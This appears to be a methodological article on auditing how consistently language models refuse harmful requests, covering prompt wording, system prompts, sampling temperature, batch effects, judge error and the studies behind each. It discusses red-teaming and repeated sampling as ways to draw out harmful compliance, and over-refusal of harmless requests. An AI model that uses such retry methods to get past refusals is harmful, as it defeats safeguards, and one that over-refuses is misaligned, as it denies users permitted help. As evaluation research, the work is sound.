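# Prompt-variation sampling for measuring refusal consistency in model audits

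## What a refusal audit tests

A refusal audit tests whether a language model declines the requests it ought to decline. The auditor sends the model a list of harmful requests, labels each response, and reports the share that the model refused. A response is a refusal if the model declines to do what the user asked, and a failure if it complies, wholly or partly, with a request the model ought to refuse. Many audits try each request in only one wording and one setting. In prompt-variation sampling, the auditor uses a stated random procedure to draw many wordings and settings for each request, then measures how often the model refuses across them.

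Models refuse because developers train them to. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. According to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them. This training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it ought to fulfil. When Röttger and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it refused on the grounds that it would not help anyone obtain illegal substances. Over-refusal matters to an audit because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a list of harmful requests.

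Studies disagree about how closely over-refusal and harmful compliance are related. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more innocent ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe output, so a model that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly, without declining, does badly on the first measure and well on the second. Either way, an audit needs some requests that the model should fulfil.

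### From item to rate

The procedure starts from a test item: one underlying request, considered apart from its wording and setting. The tester places the item in a template, the fixed text (instructions, a role description, or nothing at all) that surrounds every item in the test. The result is a prompt. The model answers it, up to some limit on length, and a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, labels the response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Judges make mistakes, so some labels are wrong. The last step is division:

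R(t) = (1/N) × Σ r( f( t(xᵢ) ) )

Here xᵢ is one of N items, t is the template, f is the model, and r is 1 when the judge's label is "refusal" and 0 otherwise. If the model refuses 184 of 200 items, R(t) is 92 percent. That figure applies only to template t, a detail that is easy to omit when quoting it.

Settings that seem minor can also change the measured rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of prompts that draw out harmful behaviour, which is the opposite of a refusal rate. It found that changing how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model was allowed to write could shift this share by up to 30 percent under the scoring rules then in use, so it fixed the length at 512 tokens.

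### The layers of a prompt

What the user types is often the smallest part of what the model receives. Ahead of it comes the system prompt, in which the company deploying the model sets out a role and rules. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes documents or the output of tools. Everything around the request is its context. Take a harmless invented item, a question about how to open a filing cabinet after losing the key, and put it in three settings:

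| Setting | System prompt | Earlier turns | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | None | How do I open a filing cabinet if I've lost the key? |
| Furniture shop | Answer customers' questions about our office furniture | The customer has asked what a replacement key costs | The same |
| Homework helper | Help pupils aged nine to twelve, on school subjects only | The pupil has asked about fractions | The same |

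A model ought to help in the first two. In the third, a model that declines may only be following the operator's rule. A different label there would not necessarily be an inconsistency, because the context can change the right answer as well as the model's answer.

The top layer, the system prompt, can change refusal rates on its own. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of 250 safe questions with its original system prompt and 14 percent without it. Chat models receive the whole prompt as one stream of text, with special markers showing where each layer begins. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that leaving out those markers raised compliance with unsafe requests by 7 to 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Gemma models. Compliance stayed about the same in Llama 3 models.

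### Why one prompt can get several answers

Suppose the tester fixes every layer and sends the identical prompt twice. The answers may still differ, and the first reason is deliberate. At each step the model gives every candidate token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If the only possible openings are "Sorry", with a score of 2, and "Sure", with a score of 1, the model opens with "Sorry" about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 88 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Above 0, it uses a random number to pick the token, and the seed is the starting value of the random-number generator. The same seed should reproduce the same picks.

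Even at temperature 0, a hosted model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user's prompt can still get slightly different scores from run to run because it lands in a different batch each time. If two candidate tokens nearly tie, that difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then builds on that choice. Batch size varies with server load, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose analysis Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers. *Stochastic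 CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns its customers about the effect and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes on its side. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, so it could also affect results at higher temperatures, where the software samples from those probabilities.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the model and the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the standard deviation of accuracy under different hardware. For one reasoning model on the AIME'24 competition problems, it was 3.85 percentage points with two graphics processors and 8.39 with four. For Llama 3.1 8B, which writes no long chain of reasoning, it was 1.92 points on the same problems and 1 point or less on MATH500, a larger set. For refusals, Larsen (2025), in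 *The Instability of Safety*, reran harmful prompts on four small models at temperature 0 and saw the label change on 5 to 12 percent of them, though some of those changes came from the judge. A developer can install software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, but someone testing through a public interface can't control the server's load.

### How the refusal benchmarks present their items

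Researchers have mostly measured refusal with public benchmarks. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with their work on automated attacks, is a list of harmful requests, all of which Xie and colleagues note are phrased as commands ("write", "explain"). XSTest, from the same year, uses questions instead. It has 250 safe items and 200 unsafe ones, each a single English sentence, which Röttger and colleagues put to the models at temperature 0. The unsafe items are small edits of the safe ones, for example asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Because such an edit changes what the user wants, comparing the two responses tests whether the model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones, but not whether it still refuses when the same request is reworded.

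HarmBench (2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 100 come with a passage of context that the request refers to and another 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues built the benchmark to compare 18 methods of red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail. These methods write the test prompts, so the wording varies. But because they search for wordings that work, they cannot show how common such wordings are. OR-Bench (2024) is far larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful seed into five harmless requests that still looked risky, then filtered the results with three other models. Each rewrite is a new item, because the request itself has changed. Cui and colleagues ran all their models without a system prompt.

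SORRY-Bench varies the wording of its prompts systematically. Xie and colleagues wrote 440 unsafe requests as commands, ten for each of 44 topics, then altered each in 20 ways, such as turning it into a question, adding slang or misspellings, appealing to authority, encoding it in a cipher, or translating it into languages from French to Tamil. This produced 8,800 more prompts. They mostly tested models with no system prompt and at a temperature of 0.7, and because of cost, they tried the altered prompts on only some of the models. They also chose the 20 alterations by hand instead of sampling them at random from the ways people write, so an average over them has no obvious meaning beyond those 20.

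Some studies still use a fixed set-up. In 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas collected over 7.1 million prompt-response pairs, using greedy decoding throughout and each model's standard chat format where it had one. A sample that large makes the estimate for the chosen set-up more precise, but it adds no information about other set-ups.

### Where the worry about templates came from

The suspicion that a single prompt template can mislead developed in capability tests, which use questions with known answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as whether a colon or a line break followed "Passage", whether words were in capitals or lower case, and whether options were numbered (A) or [A]. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, the best accuracy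 minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they report was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B won by two points or more in one format, the other won by at least as much in another format about 14 percent of the time. Sclar and colleagues asked researchers to report a range of scores across plausible formats instead of a single score.

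Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for wording. They had a model paraphrase the instructions of benchmark tasks, checked some 5,000 paraphrases by hand, and ran 20 models on 39 tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, some pair of valid paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28 percent on average and raised that of a larger version of the same model by 46 percent.

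Both studies scored answers mechanically, by comparing probabilities or matching strings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, repeated the exercise with 12 templates and had a language model judge whether each answer was correct in meaning. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had ranged from 25 to 90 percent under mechanical scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They concluded that the scoring method caused much of the reported sensitivity.

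That seems right for average accuracy, and it should lower confidence in the 76-point figure. But the paper's own human check found that individual answers were less consistent. Annotators read answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates, and only 73 percent of the questions were answered right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52 percent. An average can therefore stay stable while individual answers change. Those changes matter in a refusal audit, because an item that a model refuses in eleven templates and fulfils in the twelfth is a failure that some user may come across. None of these three studies tested refusals, so their numbers don't carry over to refusal audits, but they do give a reason to check refusals for the same inconsistency.

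### The external auditor

An external auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model and reports a conclusion others rely on. The developer's own testers look for faults for colleagues to fix, and can test again afterwards. An external auditor usually gets one visit, on the developer's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a 2026 report, describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release, but it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 or more. NPR found no law requiring developers to admit outside testers.

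Outside auditors bring specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective, but their independence is limited. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, discloses that its free access to companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Outside auditors also know less about the systems they test. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because the public interface reportedly rewrites or wraps prompts in undisclosed ways. If so, auditors may not know the full prompt template used in their own tests.

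Readers of an audit want to know how the model behaves in shops, schools and hospitals, under system prompts that the auditor never saw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. For refusals, the difficulty is deciding what an auditor may conclude about other templates if a model refuses 92 percent of harmful requests in one.

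## What counts as consistent refusal, and what repeating one prompt shows

A model that refuses 92 percent of harmful items in one template may do so firmly or by a narrow margin, and the rate is the same either way. Calling its refusals consistent can mean four different things:

- The model refuses again when it receives exactly the same prompt (repetition).
- It refuses when the user asks for the same thing in other words (rewording).
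- It refuses when the context changes but the request is still one it ought to refuse, for example under another company's system prompt (context).
- It refuses the worst prompt that anyone can find (worst case).

Each claim needs its own test. To test repetition, the tester only has to send the same prompt again. Testing rewording and context takes a set of variants, and the result depends on how those variants were produced. To test the worst case, the tester has to try hard to break the model. A single prompt that gets past the refusal disproves the worst-case claim, which can't be proved by any number of failed attempts.

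The worst-case claim implies the other three, but none of them implies it. Consistent refusal of a repeated prompt also doesn't imply consistent refusal of reworded versions. A model that runs at temperature 0, on software that prevents batch effects from changing the calculations, gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. It may refuse that prompt every time and still comply when the user changes one word. A model that always complies is also perfectly consistent, so consistent answers can still be bad.

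### Three ways to add up failures

Let p(i,v) be the probability that the model's response to item i in variant v is a failure. Repetition concerns p for one variant, while rewording and context concern p across many. The worst-case claim is that p is close to zero for every v that anyone could write. With N items that the model ought to refuse and M variants of each, a tester can summarise the results in three ways:

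average failure rate = (1/NM) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p(i,v)

expected share of items with any failure = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − Πᵥ (1 − p(i,v))]

maximum = the largest p(i,v) over all i and v

The average is the chance of a failure on a prompt picked at random from the N × M prompts in the test. It gives every prompt equal weight, though real users would send some prompts more often than others.

The any-failure formula assumes one independent response per variant. The product is the probability that item i has no failures across all M variants. Adding variants or repeats can only raise the any-failure share, so the share means little without the number of tries.

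The maximum is the failure rate on the tested variant where the model fails most often, and an untested variant could have a higher rate. Estimating the maximum requires running each prompt several times, because a single response gives a rate of either 0 or 1.

Suppose a tester puts 100 items in 20 variants each, collects one response to each of the 2,000 prompts, and finds 40 failures. Three quite different models fit that result:

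| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the failures fall | 40 items fail once each, two in every variant | 2 items fail in all 20 variants | The same 20 items fail in each of 2 variants |
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Items with any failure | 40% | 2% | 20% |
| Failure rate of the worst item | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Refusal rate in a single template | 98% in all 20 | 98% in all 20 | 100% in 18, 80% in 2 |

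All three models refuse 98 percent of the time. An auditor who used only one template would report 98 percent for models A and B, whichever template it was, but 100 percent for model C with 18 of the 20 templates. Model B's developer needs to fix two topics, while model C's needs to fix two phrasings or settings.

Model A is the hardest to interpret. A model with a 2 percent chance of failing on each prompt, whatever the wording, would also produce 40 failures on average, spread over about 33 items because some items would fail more than once. So model A's failures may have nothing to do with the variants. The tester can check by resending the 40 prompts that failed. If nearly all fail again, the variant matters, but if only one or two do, the failures were probably due to chance.

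### How failures accumulate over repeats

If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that fails 1 percent of the time, which has about a 60 percent chance of failing at least once in 90 tries.

They also tried this on a real model, sending 50 unchanged requests from AdvBench 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In a single pass, the model had complied with none of the 50 requests. Over 100 tries, a judge model found at least one failure to refuse for half of them. A cruder judge, which checked only for stock refusal phrases, found at least one failure for every request, but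 some of the responses it counted as failures were incoherent. An informal reading by hand put the share of requests with at least one failure at about 42 percent.

If all 50 requests were equally likely to fail, and half of them failed at least once in 100 tries, the failure rate would be about 0.7 percent per response. At that rate, a model would get through a single pass over the 50 requests without a failure about 70 percent of the time, so a clean single pass is quite compatible with failures on half the requests when each is tried 100 times. The requests surely aren't equally risky, though, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the failure rate per response.

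Failures seem to cluster on certain prompts. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, recorded which of 2,650 prompts each of seven models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each refused prompt. At temperature 1.0, Qwen 2.5 7B refused again in about 94.5 percent of responses. If the remaining 5.5 percent had been spread evenly across the prompts, about 43 percent of prompts would have had at least one non-refusal in ten, but only 17 percent did. Garbled responses may explain part of the difference, since they count as neither refusals nor non-refusals, but most of the lost refusals probably came from a minority of prompts. Some of the prompts were harmless, so a non-refusal was not always a failure.

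### Larsen's stability index

Larsen looked at repetition across several temperatures. In the October 2026 revision of the study, the models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each received 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, in their original wording, at four temperatures with five seeds each. That makes 20 settings and 70,080 responses in all. A judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and Larsen then computed a Safety Stability Index for each prompt:

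SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / (number of responses)

A prompt that gets 14 refusals, four partial compliances and two compliances scores 14/20, or 0.70. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The index doesn't depend on which label is most common, so a prompt that always gets full compliance scores 1.0. The index, applied across the variants for the three invented models above, averages 0.98 for models A and C and 1.00 for model B, which always fails on two items. None of the models has an unstable item. An auditor who reports the index therefore needs to report the failure rate with it.

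The flip rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of prompts that got more than one label. Across all 20 settings it ran from 18.4 percent for Gemma to 27.7 percent for Qwen 3. Within one temperature, where only the seed changed, it was lower:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
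| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The table's rates come from five responses per prompt, which offer fewer chances for a flip than 20, so they are not directly comparable with the overall rates. Many of the flips are between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged partial compliance with compliance, which fits the definition of failure used here, the mean flip rate over the 20 settings fell from 24.9 to 17.8 percent.

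More flips did not mean more compliance. At temperature 1.0, flips were most common on average, but the compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that high-temperature responses may be too incoherent to help anyone. A tester would therefore rank this setting worst by flips alone but best by compliance alone.

#### Copyright requests

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests. Of these, 89.3 percent were unstable, and their mean index was 0.568. In contrast, 22 percent of the 118 prompts about hacking were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen counts between roughly 59 and 125 unstable prompts per model, depending on the judge, so the 100 or so unstable copyright prompts are probably most of the total. Larsen attributes the instability to model uncertainty about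 whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all.

This makes it hard to apply the overall flip rate to another test. A list with no copyright requests would probably give a much lower rate for the same models, and an auditor worried about weapons or self-harm would learn little from the overall rate.

#### One response against many

Larsen also checked how often one or a few responses match the majority label over many. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response drawn from the 20 settings matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time, three responses 95.1 percent, and ten responses 97.8 percent. At a fixed temperature, with the majority taken over five seeds, a single response matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0.

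These figures probably overstate how useful a single response is for an audit. Agreement with the majority label helps estimate whether a model usually refuses, but it doesn't measure the chance of noticing that the model sometimes fails. If a model fails to refuse a prompt on five of 20 tries, the majority label is refusal, so a single refusal counts as correct even though it misses a one-in-four failure rate. At that rate, even three independent tries would miss the failure 42 percent of the time.

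A majority of refusals also matters little to a persistent user, who needs only one compliant response. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For these, the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two. That median would overstate the risk if applied to all combinations, because it excludes the 87 percent that never complied fully in 20 tries.

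#### When the judge changes

Some of the flips depend on which judge labels the responses. For the same Llama 3.1 8B responses, 32 percent of prompts flipped when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and 27.3 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. For the two models whose responses both judges labelled, the judges agreed on 89.1 percent of responses. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent.

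Larsen cautions against treating the fall as a measure of judge error, because the responses that divide the judges may be the truly borderline ones. Discarding responses also leaves fewer chances for a flip. A cleaner check used only prompts where the model gave five identical responses at temperature 0, so any flip in the labels had to come from the judge. Llama gave identical responses for 73.4 percent of prompts and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6 percent. The Claude judge gave mixed labels to nine of Qwen's 154 such prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also finds judge effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, where it attributes 73 percent of the variance in ratings to terms that involve the judge.

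### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers sometimes heat or shake a component so that faults appear within days instead of years. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applies this idea to language models by repeating each prompt many times and raising the sampling temperature. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, first collecting three responses per prompt at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

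For two of the models, Broadwater gives failure rates at temperature 0 under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also responses that never explicitly decline | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

How much more often Gemma fails than GPT-OSS depends heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma fails about four times as often under the narrowest definition, 11 times as often under the middle one, and two and a half times as often under the broadest. The middle definition counts a response as a failure if it deflects or offers an alternative without openly refusing, and it is debatable whether all such responses are unsafe.

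Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. Under the broadest definition, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times per 100,000 queries and GPT-OSS about 7,800 times. These estimates apply only to queries like the 90 in the test, and most users don't make such requests.

In the short test, the two models scored almost the same, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that comparisons between models change under repeated sampling. The gap between these two does widen in the long test, but GPT-OSS stays ahead on every definition.

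The repeats probably didn't cause the change either. Collecting more responses to the same prompts at the same temperature makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. In the short test, an explicit refusal scored one point, a response that never explicitly declined scored half a point, and harmful or garbled responses scored zero. Under that rule, Gemma's labels from the 100-response test give a score of about 0.876, well below its earlier 0.978. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over 270 responses, so something else probably differed between the two tests, possibly the judging. For all four models, the repeats did lower the share of prompts with no failures, but that share would fall for any model whose answers vary at all.

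Temperature had little effect on three of the models. For GPT-OSS, the failure rate on the broad definition fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8. Like Larsen's compliance figures, these results suggest that temperature 0 may not be the safest setting, although much of the failure rate at temperature 0 came from gibberish.

### Isolating the effect of batching

In both studies, some variation remained at temperature 0, possibly because users' requests were batched. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this by comparing pairs of responses with the same prompt, model and temperature but different batch conditions. The prompts included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as well as safety prompts, so that a tester could tell whether batching disturbs refusals in particular or answers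 in general.

The first experiment covered three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. After correction for scoring errors, safety labels changed in about 0.16 percent of cases, close to the 0.14 percent for labels on the ordinary questions. The uncorrected safety rate was 0.51 percent, which made refusals look unusually inconsistent. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words.

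Across 15 models, the difference between safety and ordinary questions disappeared, and flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. Most flips were in the harmless direction, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often batching changed its output at all (a correlation of 0.91). How developers had trained a model for safety had no detectable association with its flip rate.

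In a further experiment, Kadadekar took 55 cases that had changed label before and reran them on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In its standard mode, 22 of the labels flipped. In a mode that makes the calculation independent of the batch, neither the labels nor the response text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips, but the cases were hand-picked for being sensitive to batching, so there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

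Kadadekar's 0.16 percent and Larsen's 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0 measure different things. Larsen counts a prompt if any of five responses gets a different label, and uses three labels where many benchmarks use two. The models also differ. Still, reading the flips by hand removed nearly three quarters of Kadadekar's candidates, and Larsen's flips have not been checked this way. Kadadekar relied on a single reviewer, so that correction is uncertain.

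### Repeats as the baseline for wording effects

A tester might check whether wording matters by sending an item in two wordings and comparing the labels. The model may refuse one and comply with the other by chance, even if the wording has no effect. If the model fails the item 10 percent of the time in either wording, the two labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

The problem gets worse with more variants. An item with a 5 percent chance of failing under each wording will show at least one failure in 20 wordings about 64 percent of the time. Most items could therefore flip under rewording even if wording has no effect on the model's behavior.

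Repeats separate the two effects. For one item, code a failure as 1 and a refusal as 0, and draw the variants at random. The variance of the result then splits into two parts:

total variance = mean over v of p(i,v) × (1 − p(i,v)) + variance over v of p(i,v)

The total variation in responses across prompt variants includes both the variation that would remain if the tester kept sending the same prompt and the effect of the variant. With one response per variant, a tester sees only the total.

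If an item fails in four of 20 variants, with one response to each, those four wordings may always fail and the other 16 never fail, or every wording may fail 20 percent of the time. The total variance is 0.16 either way, but all of it comes from the wording in the first case and none of it does in the second. A second response to each variant would tell the cases apart, because the two responses to a variant would always have the same label in the first case but would agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) in the second.

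The number of tries has to match as well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with as many tries as the attack gets. Of the eight attacks they tried on Llama 2, the best got a harmful answer to 30 percent of the requests, according to the judge model. Sending the unmodified requests 100 times got harmful answers to 50 percent. The attacks had only between one and 25 tries, so this doesn't show that they are useless. But an attack with many tries can look effective mostly because of the number of tries.

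Studies of rewording need the same baseline. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that over 20 percent of refusals flipped for some text requests when the prompt changed, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) finds that some models accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject a close paraphrase. These flips are evidence of an effect of wording only to the extent that their rate exceeds the rate for identical prompts, measured with the same judge and at the same temperature.

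### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Kadadekar's hand-checked cases come from models with 1 to 3 billion. Both say their results may not hold for much larger models.

Model size alone doesn't seem to determine how consistently a model refuses. In Howard and colleagues' tests at temperature 1.0, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 gave at least one non-refusal in ten responses on 14 percent of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than a third of the size, the figure was 3 percent. Differences in training probably matter more, at least within this size range.

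There is much less evidence for large commercial models. Broadwater found some failures in GPT-4o when repeating prompts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* reports flips in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those occurred when the prompts changed. Both models are now several generations old, and none of these studies measured repetition on a current frontier model.

The mechanism should carry over to frontier models, because any model that picks its words at random can start a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The rates may differ, because developers may have trained frontier models harder on refusals, and a company can run a separate classifier that screens prompts or stops a harmful response partway through. If such a filter caught nine failures in ten, users would see a tenth of the model's own failure rate. Even a rate of one in a thousand matters for a service with millions of users,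 some of whom will keep trying.

An auditor therefore has to measure repeat variation on the model under audit, using the same temperature and interface as its users. This takes relatively few responses when the failure rate is several percent, but many more when it is low. If a model fails on 0.1 percent of responses, 20 repeats of each of 50 items will produce one failure on average, and more than a third of the time they will produce none.

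## Rewording the request

Once a tester knows how often the labels change when the prompt stays the same, the next step is to change the wording. The variants need to differ enough from the original to be a useful test while still asking for the same thing.

### Making a paraphrase set

The tester starts with seeds, one original wording for each test item. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) notes that writing every variant by hand is too slow for a large benchmark, so testers usually have a language model write the variants and then check them. The instructions to that model affect what the test can find. That study's instructions required questions to stay questions, which is sensible for exam questions, but in a refusal test the same requirement would rule out turning a command into a question, one of the changes Xie and colleagues tried.

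Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe a fairly careful procedure. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions about facts and mathematics, sometimes neutrally and sometimes in a particular style. A first filter removed rewrites that had barely changed:

overlap = (words shared with the original) / (words in the shorter text)

They kept only rewrites with an overlap below 0.8. The earlier question, "How do I open a filing cabinet if I've lost the key?", has 12 words. Changing "a" to "my" keeps 11 of them, an overlap of 0.92, so the filter drops that version. "I've lost the key to my filing cabinet. How can I get it open?" shares nine words, an overlap of 0.75, so it passes.

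Two more filters checked whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether it asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked entailment, meaning whether one text follows from the other. The smaller model checked both directions because a rewrite can add a condition. For example, someone who asks how to open a filing cabinet quietly is also asking how to open it, but someone who asks how to open it isn't necessarily asking how to do so quietly.

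People then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports 97 to 98 percent agreement on 1,072 pairs, using the same question of whether both versions "ask the exact same thing". Automatic checks do worse on rewrites designed to cause errors. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks image-analysis models with paraphrased prompts, compared its model-based check with hand labels on 310 pairs and found that the check had low precision, accepting many paraphrases that had changed the meaning. Most of those errors were in pairs the check had given its top score. An auditor therefore can't rely on another study's agreement rate and has to check a sample of their own variants.

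Even a small error rate in rewording matters when model failures are rare. If 3 percent of the accepted variants of harmful items have become harmless requests, a model that handles every prompt correctly will answer them, and a tester who expects it to refuse every variant will report a 3 percent failure rate.

The last step is to draw a fixed number of the surviving variants for each item at random, before seeing any responses. The sample represents only the rewordings that one model writes and the filters let through, a narrower range than people produce. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on the instability real users would meet. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less, but in the worst case a model's answers to 47 percent of a benchmark's questions got conflicting labels. Stricter filtering didn't change their conclusions.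 The study did not test refusals of harmful requests.

### ParaGuard

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* applies a similar procedure to over-refusal. Its dataset, ParaGuard, starts from 2,000 seeds drawn from OR-Bench and two other collections of harmless prompts that look risky. For each seed, the authors generated five variants by changing words, shifting the tone, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the whole request. Each variant had to pass three filters:

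- **Meaning:** a similarity of at least 0.60 to the seed. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
- **Wording:** a character overlap with the seed of at most 0.90.
- **Risk:** a score between 0.30 and 0.70 from a set of automatic safety classifiers.

The paper calls the last one a harmlessness filter, but it also removes variants that look clearly safe. That concentrates the set on borderline wording, where over-refusal is likely, so the refusal rates don't apply to ordinary rewordings.

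The paper's main measure is the Confusion Index. For each refused prompt r, the software finds the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and gives each pair a score:

score(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is how much the words of the two prompts differ in the model's internal representation. Probability shift is how differently the model predicts those words, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how unlikely the model rates each prompt as a whole. The index for r is the average over the five pairs, and the index for the model is the average over all refused prompts. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score 0.75 or more.

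| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

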